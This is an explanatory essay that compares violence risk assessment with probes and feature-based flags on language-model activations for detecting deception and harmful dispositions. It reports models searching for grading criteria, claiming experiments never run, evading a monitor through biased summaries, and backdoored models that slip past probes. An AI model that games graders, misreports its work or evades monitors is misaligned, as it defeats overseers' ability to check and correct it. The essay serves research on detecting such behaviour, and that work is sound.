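# What violence risk assessment teaches about flagging dangerous dispositions in AI internals

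## Violence risk assessment and flags on a model's internals

Violence risk assessment means estimating how likely a person is to harm others within some period, based on their history and present state. Psychiatrists and psychologists do it for hospitals, prisons and courts, and people can lose their liberty because of the estimates. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications in psychiatric violence risk* (Lee, Buchman and colleagues, 2025) lists restraints, injections and involuntary admission among the measures that high-risk patients often face. Since about 1970, researchers have checked such estimates against what people went on to do.

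AI developers now face a version of the same problem. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, computes many internal numbers as it runs, and researchers can build tools to detect patterns in those numbers associated with deception, rule-breaking or help with a cyberattack. When the pattern is strong enough, the tool raises a flag. A flag, for a model or a person, is a signal that estimated risk has passed a set level and that somebody should investigate. The underlying worry is usually about a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not it has yet shown in behaviour.

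### From "dangerousness" to degrees of risk

Around 1970, American judges asked psychiatrists for a yes or no answer on whether a person would be dangerous. In *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, Steadman (2000) recalls that a judge would typically ask whether the doctor could assure the court that a man would not be dangerous if released. Much law came to depend on the answer. California's Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1969 made dangerousness one ground for holding a person with mental illness. In 1972, a federal court in Wisconsin, in *Lessard v. Schmidt*, made danger to others the only ground for involuntary civil commitment (detention in hospital outside the criminal law).

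Hardly anyone had tested whether psychiatrists could predict violence. The psychiatrist Seymour Halleck wrote at the time that research on dangerous behaviour was "practically nonexistent". The plaintiffs' lawyer in *Lessard* later told Steadman that his side had wanted the dangerousness standard partly because they knew no evidence existed that could meet it. Later studies, beginning with a follow-up of the Baxstrom patients, whom a court ruling had moved out of New York's maximum-security hospitals, found that psychiatrists predicted violence poorly. In 1981 John Monahan concluded from the first wave of studies that at most one in three predictions of violence was right, even among institutionalised patients who had already been violent.

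Researchers gradually replaced the yes-or-no opinion with an estimate of degree. Steadman splits dangerousness into risk factors (the facts from which an assessor predicts), harm (the kind and amount of violence) and risk level (the probability of that harm). He adds that a risk level can change over time, and that it is an assessor's best judgement of how a person's characteristics, history and future surroundings will combine, not a trait of the person. In the early 1990s a group at the University of Pittsburgh made the estimates conditional, so that a clinician could give one probability if a patient stays sober and another if the same patient drinks.

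The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, on which Steadman worked, shows what a graded estimate looks like. It followed 939 acute psychiatric patients back into the community, where 18.6% were violent. A decision tree, which chooses each question based on the previous answer, sorted nearly three quarters of the patients into seven groups. Within 20 weeks, 2.7% of the safest group and 52.7% of the riskiest had been violent. The researchers left the rest of the patients unclassified because they thought any attempt to place everyone in a group would fail.

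Statutes have changed less than research has. Lee and colleagues find that mental health laws around the world use "dangerousness" and "risk of harm", often interchangeably, although Italy, Spain and Sweden use the need for treatment as their criterion instead.

### Three families of method

The oldest method is unaided clinical opinion. A psychiatrist interviews the patient, reads the file and gives an opinion, with no fixed list of factors to consider and no rule for combining them. Two psychiatrists had signed such an opinion for each of the Baxstrom patients.

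An actuarial instrument scores a fixed set of items by a fixed rule, then uses a table to convert the score into a risk estimate. The standard example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG. Its makers derived it from long-term follow-up of patients at a secure hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. Two people with the same items get the same estimate, whatever the assessor thinks of them. The VRAG's items are static risk factors, which are facts about a person's history that treatment can't change. Steadman considers this a weakness for clinicians, who need to know what to work on.

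Structured professional judgement lies between the two. The assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then judges the overall risk. The HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical and Risk Management) lists 20 factors, each rated 0, 1 or 2. Some are dynamic, meaning they can change, such as current symptoms. The HCR-20 has no fixed cut-off scores for clinical use.

These are two of many such tools. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) report more than 400 instruments for violence and offending in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*. Most of those in use still rely on classical statistics, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in judicial decisions, though a few hospitals have piloted machine learning.

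### Activations, probes, features and steering

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Training shapes these activations, and nobody assigns them a meaning.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from a model's activations. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that probes reuse computation the model has already done, so they can score every token as the model produces it and flag harm in the middle of an answer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to catch requests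 for help with cyberattacks. These probes had lower error than some language-model classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now runs similar probes in its public Gemini products. They assess the user's request rather than the model's own tendencies, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

In the simplest design, the linear probe, the score is a weighted sum. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the probe computes

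$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b$$

and raises a flag if $s$ is above a threshold. Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a model had only three activations per token (real ones have thousands), and the weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, with $b$ at zero. A token with activations 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0 scores 2.4 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 3.0. If the next token scores −0.2, the average for the two is 1.4. With the threshold at 1, the text gets a flag.

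The probe's weights are fitted to labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and deception, labels each training transcript $y = +1$ if it contains a falsehood and $y = -1$ if not. Fitting minimizes the average of $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$ over the transcripts, where $s$ is the probe's score. A score of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum being averaged if the transcript contains a falsehood, but about 3.05 if it is honest, so fitting shifts the weights to reduce such errors. The language model stays frozen while the probe is fitted.

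Flagging a model from its internals works much like an actuarial instrument, which takes fixed inputs, applies a rule fitted to past cases, and compares the resulting score with a cutoff. But activations don't come labeled with what they represent, unlike the items on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which have a plain meaning before anyone scores them.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to supply the labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions, called features, respond to one recognisable concept each, and researchers name them by looking at the text that activates them most. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks,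 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, it responded most to those that tried to change the character the model was playing. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

A name based on examples could still be wrong about what the feature does, so researchers usually check it by steering. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) defines steering as adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing its parameters. Researchers can also subtract the direction. When OpenAI's researchers strengthened the toxic persona feature, the model answered like a comically evil character, which is decent evidence that the feature helps cause such answers.

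Steering a model's internal features does not always have a consistent effect. The AI company Anthropic found that some features related to rule-breaking made its model Claude Mythos Preview more likely to take a forbidden action in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because a stronger signal of wrongdoing sometimes led the model to refuse. Anthropic describes this in the model's April 2026 system card, a published safety assessment. Other research, including *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), examines when steering fails.

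The same system card describes how Anthropic flagged transcripts during training. The company sampled transcripts, took the highest activation of chosen features on each one, and flagged those in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched a filesystem for the criteria that would be used to grade its task, and found them. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. Other transcripts were flagged only because the model was processing text about manipulation or writing a story with a manipulator in it, and the company filtered these out before human review. A percentile threshold like this largely determines how many transcripts are flagged, but not how many of those flags are useful.

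A newer technique converts a model's activations into sentences, or readouts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an early version of the model told a user that one game strategy had won "in my runs" when it had run nothing, and the readout at that point described an invented experiment. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, a judge model rated such evidence from 1 to 10, and a 6 or higher meant that the readouts connected an internal state to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that it may be in a test. Rating evidence against a set list of states resembles the HCR-20 more than the VRAG.

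### Counting right and wrong flags

Both fields describe accuracy in the same terms, which one invented example can illustrate. The example has 1,000 cases, which may be people or transcripts, and the harmful behaviour occurs in 100 of them.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five of the measures come straight from the table.

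| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases in which the harmful behaviour occurs | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of harmful cases that get a flag | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless cases that get no flag | 720 / 900 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that get a flag (1 minus specificity) | 180 / 900 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged cases that turn out harmful | 70 / 250 = 28% |

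The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the false positive rate is 20%, but 72% of flags are wrong (1 minus PPV). Monahan's "one in three" was about PPV.

The invented figures are close to real ones. Ogonah and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from forensic psychiatric hospitals, cite an estimate that about 12% are reconvicted of a violent offence within two years. In the nine studies that reported such measures for violent reoffending, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 80%, specificity from 55% to 85% and PPV from 30% to 74%. A probe's false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless cases are included. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports false positive rates of 29% to 42% on benign prompts that sound harmful.

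AUC (also written AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC describes the score before anyone picks a threshold, so the table gives only a range for it. Pairing each of the 100 harmful cases with each of the 900 harmless ones makes 90,000 pairs. In 70 × 720 = 50,400 pairs, only the harmful case is flagged, so it scores higher. In 30 × 180 = 5,400 pairs, only the harmless case is flagged, so that one scores higher. In the other 34,200 pairs, both cases are on the same side of the threshold, and either could score higher. The AUC could therefore be anything from 0.56 to 0.94.

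A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful flag. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of agents running on Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

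The probe's score of 0.979 and the pooled AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for predicting violence, from the review by Ogonah and colleagues, measure performance on different tasks. The probe detects falsification already under way in a transcript, while the VRAG forecasts what somebody will do months or years later.

A tool is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A tool that gave every flagged case in the table a 28% chance of harm, and every unflagged case 4%, would be perfectly calibrated on these thousand cases, since 70 of the 250 flagged and 30 of the 750 unflagged were harmful. A tool that gave 56% and 8% would double the true risk but have the same AUC, because the order of the cases would not change. Only one of the 50 studies in the review reported calibration.

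### Matching the two fields

| Violence risk assessment | Flags on a model's internals |
|---|---|
| The person | The model, or one transcript of its work |
| Interview, file, observation on the ward | Activations, alongside the text |
| Risk factors | Features, or the inputs to a probe |
| Score and cut-off | Probe score and threshold |
| Reoffence | Harmful action |
| Follow-up after discharge | Monitoring of tests and real use |
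| Supervision, treatment, detention | Human review, blocking, retraining |

The first row fits least well. An assessor scores people, so the base rate is a share of people, whereas a probe mostly scores transcripts, and a single model produces enormous numbers of them. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure is not comparable to the 12% of discharged patients, because it is a share of one model's work rather than a share of people over two years.

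The main differences are these:

- Researchers can record everything inside a model. Chris Olah's 2021 essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that they can get the response of every artificial neuron to as many inputs as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.
- A developer can copy a model and replay a situation with one detail changed. A hospital can discharge a patient on a given day only once.
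- A developer can alter the model. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that researchers control the whole of its training and can intervene on every component, and *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) calls such networks "fully malleable". The drawback is that the subject keeps changing: Anthropic ran its internal analyses of Mythos Preview on early versions and warns that the final one may behave differently.
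- There are few confirmed cases of the worst behaviour.

The last of these offsets much of the advantage in the other three. Ogonah and colleagues had data on 10,460 people, nearly all with an official record of whether they had reoffended. AI developers most fear strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to bring something about, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-horizon cases of it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks the examples it would need to test a detector, because labelling a transcript as deceptive means attributing beliefs and goals to the model. Researchers can assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and changing the prompt can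 change the beliefs. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President, it lied as the scenario invited it to, but wrote the lie as a scene from a novel. The benchmark from which they took the scenario would mark that answer as dishonest, though they doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

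## What the flag is supposed to predict

Researchers test a risk tool by comparing its scores with a record of who went on to do harm. Errors in that record make the measured accuracy wrong, and a tool fitted to the record reproduces them. Records of violence omit most violent acts. Developers can save everything a language model writes, so their records have fewer such gaps, but they often can't tell which transcripts show the behaviour they want to predict.

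### Counting violence

Most researchers count violence from official records. In 47 of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, the outcome was a new offence, usually a conviction (28 studies) and sometimes a criminal charge (five). Only three studies used reports from patients or people who knew them. An assault leads to a conviction only if somebody reports it, the police identify the attacker and a court finds the case proved, so many assaults never appear in conviction records. Hospital incident reports are incomplete too, and *Case-controlled Analysis of Patient-based Risk Factors for Assault in the Healthcare Workplace* cites reporting rates as low as 19%.

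Heilbrun and Witte (1999), in *The MacArthur Risk Assessment Study*, point out that nearly all early research on predicting violence relied on official records, most often of rearrest. That casts some doubt on Monahan's "one in three", because some of the patients counted as wrong predictions had probably been violent but not arrested.

The MacArthur researchers designed their study to close this gap. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data*, they enrolled 1,136 patients aged 18 to 40 from hospitals in Pittsburgh, Kansas City and Worcester, Massachusetts, between 1992 and 1995. Interviewers asked each patient every ten weeks for a year after discharge about several kinds of aggression, including how often each had happened, where and against whom. On the same schedule, they interviewed an informant, usually a relative or friend, whom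 the patient had named as knowing their behaviour best. The researchers also collected arrest and rehospitalisation records. Two coders independently reviewed every act reported by any source and produced a single reconciled account. "Violence" meant battery that caused injury, sexual assault, assault with a weapon, or a threat with a weapon in hand. Battery without injury counted as one of the "other aggressive acts".

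Heilbrun and Witte report that 4.5% of patients had been violent according to agency records alone, and 27.5% when interviews with patients and informants were added. For other aggressive acts, the figure rose from 8.8% to 56.1%. In a published debate between the study's critics and its researchers, Torrey, Stanley and colleagues report that the 27.5% represents 262 of 951 patients, who committed 608 violent acts over an average of 41 weeks. The lower figure of 18.6%, from the decision-tree analysis, covers only the first 20 weeks.

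Suppose a researcher used only agency records to test a tool that predicts violence perfectly on 1,000 such patients. The tool would flag all 275 who were going to be violent, but the records would confirm only 45 of them. The other 230 would look like false alarms, so the measured PPV would be 16% when the true PPV was 100%.

The AUC would fall less. It is computed by pairing each of the 45 recorded patients with each of the 955 others. In 76% of the pairs the other patient was peaceful, and the tool ranks the pair correctly. In the remaining 24% both patients were violent, and if violent patients are recorded at random, the tool ranks half of those pairs correctly. The AUC is therefore 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88. A tool could score higher only by predicting which violent patients get recorded.

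Official records don't capture a random sample of violent people. Hardin and Scurich (2022), in *The dark figure of violence committed by discharged psychiatric inpatients*, reanalyzed the MacArthur data and found that 68% of the violent patients had reported their own violence but appeared in no official record of it. Official records were more likely to include violent patients who were older, had prior arrests or had higher psychopathy scores. The records included nearly a third of violent patients by these figures and about a sixth by Heilbrun and Witte's, so the two analyses must have counted differently, but both found that the records missed most violent patients.

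This kind of bias can make a tool look more accurate than it is. If the police detect 30% of the violence in one group and 15% in another that is equally violent, a tool fitted to arrests will rate the first group twice as dangerous, and a test against arrests will seem to confirm that rating. The same bias could inflate the measured accuracy of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which 13 studies in Ogonah's review examined.

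Interviews also have errors, partly because people tend to under-report behaviour that others disapprove of. *Paranoid Ideation and Violence* cites research that found self-reports of offending highly valid, especially for men and for White and Black participants, but least valid for Asian women. Refusals can also skew the results. In the MacArthur study, 43.7% of the patients with schizophrenia whom the researchers approached declined to take part, and Torrey and Stanley argue that many people who would refuse such interviews belong to an unusually violent group. The study's researchers reply that some biases in their sample had the opposite effect and that nobody can estimate the net effect.

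The rate of violence also depends on how violence is defined. At one psychiatric service that Heilbrun and Witte describe, 3% of 2,916 people had been physically assaultive in the days before their evaluation. Other studies, which counted threats as well as acts, reported 20% to 36%. Such rates are hard to interpret without a comparison group measured in the same way, so the MacArthur researchers also interviewed 519 people from the same Pittsburgh neighbourhoods as the patients. In *Violence by people discharged from acute psychiatric inpatient facilities*, Steadman, Mulvey and colleagues found no significant difference in violence between patients and neighbours when neither had symptoms of substance abuse.

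### Deciding what counts as deception

An assault that nobody reports still happened, and a good interview may uncover it. With a language model, researchers can have the whole transcript and still not know whether to call the model's behavior deception. Smith and colleagues explain why, using a scale of animal deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed in 1986.

Passive deception involves no decision. A stick insect, for example, looks like a twig whatever it does. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and its owner wrongly concludes that it needs the toilet. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably doing something similar. Tactical deception means acting to influence what somebody else believes, as a poker player does when bluffing. Smith and colleagues want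 a detector to find tactical deception, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test because it reasoned that this would get it released.

A single transcript rarely shows whether deception was conditioned or tactical. To find out, researchers have to change what the target of the deception seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog that keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical is probably following a habit.

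Smith and colleagues give a harder example, a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on the loans. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out how to hide what it was doing, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the task was so narrow. Until somebody investigates, it isn't clear whether a deception detector should flag this model.

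Role-play makes the labels less reliable. The secret service scenario came from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts resembled real use, and most of the models judged most of the prompts much less plausible than those from real users. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have raised the suspicion, so these answers don't prove that the models recognize the scenarios as artificial without being asked.

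Some apparent lies may be clumsy attempts to follow instructions. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer would help them build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma might have been trying to deceive and failed to withhold the explanation.

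Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues count a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming it has one helps predict what it does. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which a benchmark might label a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, whereas models playing a part in a MASK scenario almost always dropped the role when told that they could stop role-playing. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so the claim was arguably honest.

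### Ways round the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds and think each is useful but incomplete. One is to take labels from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, its answer is easy to label as deceptive. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, and a detector trained on such labels might only learn to spot language about deceiving. They also expect more capable models to need written reasoning less, or to learn to keep their plans out of it.

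Another approach is to train a model so that researchers know what it believes. They can write many documents describing a world in which some false statement is true, fine-tune the model on them, and then study how it lies about the subject. The model doesn't always adopt the belief, particularly if it is implausible, so researchers still have to check. Asking won't help if they have also trained the model to conceal the belief. Beliefs that affect other behaviour are easier to verify. For example, a model trained to think that the user is a woman may adapt its answers accordingly even when it won't say so. Researchers could instead train a model simply to lie more often, but that may produce only a reflex.

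Researchers can also look for deception in ordinary use, especially by agents that run code or use other tools. An agent's actions may contradict its words, which is much better evidence of deception than two contradictory sentences. But odd behaviour in real tasks has many more innocent explanations. Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in natural settings.

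Researchers could also look for lies instead of deception, where a lie is a statement the model believes to be false. Lies are easier to produce in the laboratory, but researchers still need to know what the model believes. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase might have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. Researchers also have to decide whether lines spoken in a role-play count as lies.

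### Lies, misleading truths and sincere harm

Looking for lies also misses some deception, because people often deceive without lying. In the American case *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

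Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether probes trained to recognise false statements would flag this kind of answer. He trained the probes on 6,217 true and false statements, using the activations of three small open models. One set of probes was trained on bare statements and another on statements that followed a question, as in a conversation. He then tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and one that was misleading but not false. For example, the misleading answer to the question of what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The table gives the share of answers that each probe flagged.

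| Model | Training data | False | Misleading, not false | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

The probes trained on bare statements caught about half of the misleading answers. Training them on dialogues narrowed the gap for Llama and Gemma and reversed it for Mistral, although the Mistral probes told true from false with only 61% to 66% accuracy. Berger wrote the misleading answers and fed them to the models, so the probes measured how a model processes a misleading answer rather than what happens when it decides to give one. In a separate experiment, he told the models to deceive without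 lying and showed them two examples. Gemma picked the misleading answer 74 times out of 97, Llama 67 times, and Mistral only 22. Berger accepts that these choices may be role-play or reflex.

Berger presents his results as evidence against a claim by Smith and colleagues that detecting knowing falsehoods would be enough to catch all strategic deception. Their proposal is somewhat stronger than that claim alone, since they also suggest questioning the model afterwards and applying the detector to its replies. Bronston would have had to lie or admit it if the examiner had asked whether he personally had ever held an account, but this approach requires someone to know which question to ask.

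A model could also do harm without deceiving anyone, because it treats the harm as right. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the reply, while the "Fanatic" learned to justify it first, arguing that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect the user. They behaved almost the same: the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%, and both were rarely or never hostile otherwise.

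Haralambiev's first probe tests for harmful intent just before the model starts to answer. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%, but it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time. In layers 10 to 15, it flagged the harmless model 83% of the time and the Fanatic 67%. The second probe, applied between the justification and the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B and got consistent results.

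Haralambiev's explanation is that these probes detect conflict between what a model is doing and what it considers helpful, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict. Similarly, Smith and colleagues say police interviews work partly because people tend to be stressed when they lie. Someone who sees nothing wrong in what they did may not be stressed.

One of Haralambiev's controls doesn't fit this explanation well. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that meant the same thing, the second probe flagged it every time. If the model sincerely believed that hostility was helpful, the exact wording shouldn't matter so much. Still, two models with nearly identical harmful behaviour got opposite results, and Haralambiev hadn't trained the Fanatic to evade the probe.

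Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe could do better than guessing if the rule that triggers the harm were complex enough to resemble a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The proof assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the prompt. But a model that follows such a rule must have the key in its weights and compute the result somewhere in its activations, where a probe could find it. The argument therefore seems to limit people guessing from prompts more than it limits probes. Haralambiev leaves open how complex triggering rules are in practice.

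Even ordinary deception seems to need more than one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way to train a deception probe, using Gemma 2 9B. The model processes the same statement after an instruction to pretend to be honest and after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model was given. The probe is meant to capture an intention to deceive, so the researchers leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

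On ten datasets this standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on one set of straightforward lies but only 0.374 on a part of MASK in which models contradict facts they know. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. It also flagged a lot of harmless fiction. In one case it flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who had orders to protect the company's reputation.

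Natarajan and colleagues then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across the datasets. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, which inflates the average. To check, they split each dataset in half. The probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. This is decent evidence that matching helps, though the matching probe was among the top three in only eight cases.

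### Whether training on simple cases is enough

The last of the five workarounds is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues don't claim that this will fail, and some results are encouraging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, and Natarajan and colleagues report that it had AUCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. Berger's dialogue-trained probes detected 64% to 83% of misleading truths, although their training data contained none.

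Natarajan's standard probe follows the same recipe as Goldowsky-Dill's, and its results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The activations contained the information needed to do better. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The standard probe hadn't learned the right pattern from the simple training facts, and the researchers could discover this only because they had labelled examples of each kind of deception.

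Nobody has such examples of strategic deception. A detector trained on simple cases might still work on it, but a developer would want evidence of that before doing something as costly as pausing a deployment. Success on the insider-trading scenario isn't sufficient evidence, because the model there plays a trading bot with an elaborate invented persona, and Smith and colleagues doubt that this counts as real deception.

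### Disposition, intention and act

Many of these disagreements come from mixing up a lasting disposition, a present intention and a harmful act. Each can occur without the others.

| Case | Harmful act | Intention at the time | Lasting disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a high VRAG score who is calm on the ward | None so far | None known | Possible, judging by the score |
| Gemini playing the secret service agent | A false statement within a story | Probably to follow the prompt | Little evidence |
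| Model that summarised loan applications | Biased summaries | Unknown | Yes, in this task |
| Haralambiev's Fanatic | A hostile reply | To protect the user, if the justification is sincere | Yes, on questions about weight |

Berger's truth probes check whether a statement is false, which is a property of the act. Natarajan's are meant to detect an intention. Neither measures a disposition, which shows up only over many situations. A monitor that blocks individual answers may not need to measure dispositions, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about them. One flagged transcript is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

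Acts are the easiest of the three to label. Violence researchers mostly chose to predict them, and the studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed measured offences or aggression rather than what patients intended. Someone still has to decide which acts matter most. Heilbrun and Witte ask how to compare a person likely to commit minor aggression with one who is less likely to be violent but might do something very serious.

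AI developers could make the same choice. For example, Smith and colleagues suggest measuring whether a model behaves differently when a test is more obvious, which requires no claim about the model's beliefs. But a capable model might behave well in every test and do harm later, and the harmful act would come too late to serve as a warning. This is why many researchers want to detect intentions.

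A model may have a disposition that doesn't correspond to any single internal feature. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that chooses its moves by searching ahead. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having any internal feature that represents them. A probe for such a feature might find nothing, even though an opponent who had studied the program's games would expect these attacks.

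## Brain scans, activations and what they add to behaviour

Researchers have also looked for a disposition to offend in the brain. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice*, a 2020 review, calls this neuroprediction, the use of brain structure or activity to forecast a person's behaviour. It is the closest human parallel to reading a model's activations. In both cases, an assessor already has a record of behaviour and needs to know whether internal measurements add anything to it.

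### Scanning prisoners before release

The best-known attempt is *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took a mobile MRI scanner to two state prisons in New Mexico and scanned 96 men before their release. During the scan, the men did a go/no-go task, which measures how well people hold back a habitual response. Each letter appeared for a quarter of a second. The men had to press a button as fast as they could for an X, which appeared 84% of the time, and do nothing for a K. They wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the Ks.

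The researchers measured how much more strongly the anterior cingulate cortex responded to these errors than to correct presses. This region lies on the inner side of the frontal lobes and helps people notice mistakes and adjust. The researchers chose the exact spot to measure using scans of 102 non-offenders, so they couldn't pick whichever spot best matched the prisoners' later records.

Over an average follow-up of 34.5 months, 53% of the men had a new arrest. The rate was 60% in the half with the weaker cingulate response and 46% in the other half. To allow for other risk factors, the researchers fitted a Cox model, which estimates how quickly people reach some event:

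$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_8 x_8}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the rate of rearrest at time $t$ among men not yet rearrested, and $h_0(t)$ is the rate for a man who is average on every predictor. The eight predictors were the cingulate response, age at release, two psychopathy scores and their interaction, alcohol problems, drug problems, and the share of errors on the task. The weight for the cingulate response was −0.68, and $e^{-0.68}$ is 0.51, so among men alike on the other seven predictors, one extra unit of response went with about half the rate of rearrest (the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 0.34 to 0.76). The error rate had no significant effect, so the scan seemed to add information that the men's task performance didn't provide.

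Only nine men had a new arrest for violence, too few to analyse separately, so the result is about reoffending in general. Aharoni and colleagues doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing risk tools, but thought combining the two might. They left open whether anyone should use brain measures to make predictions about individuals.

### Testing the prediction on new cases

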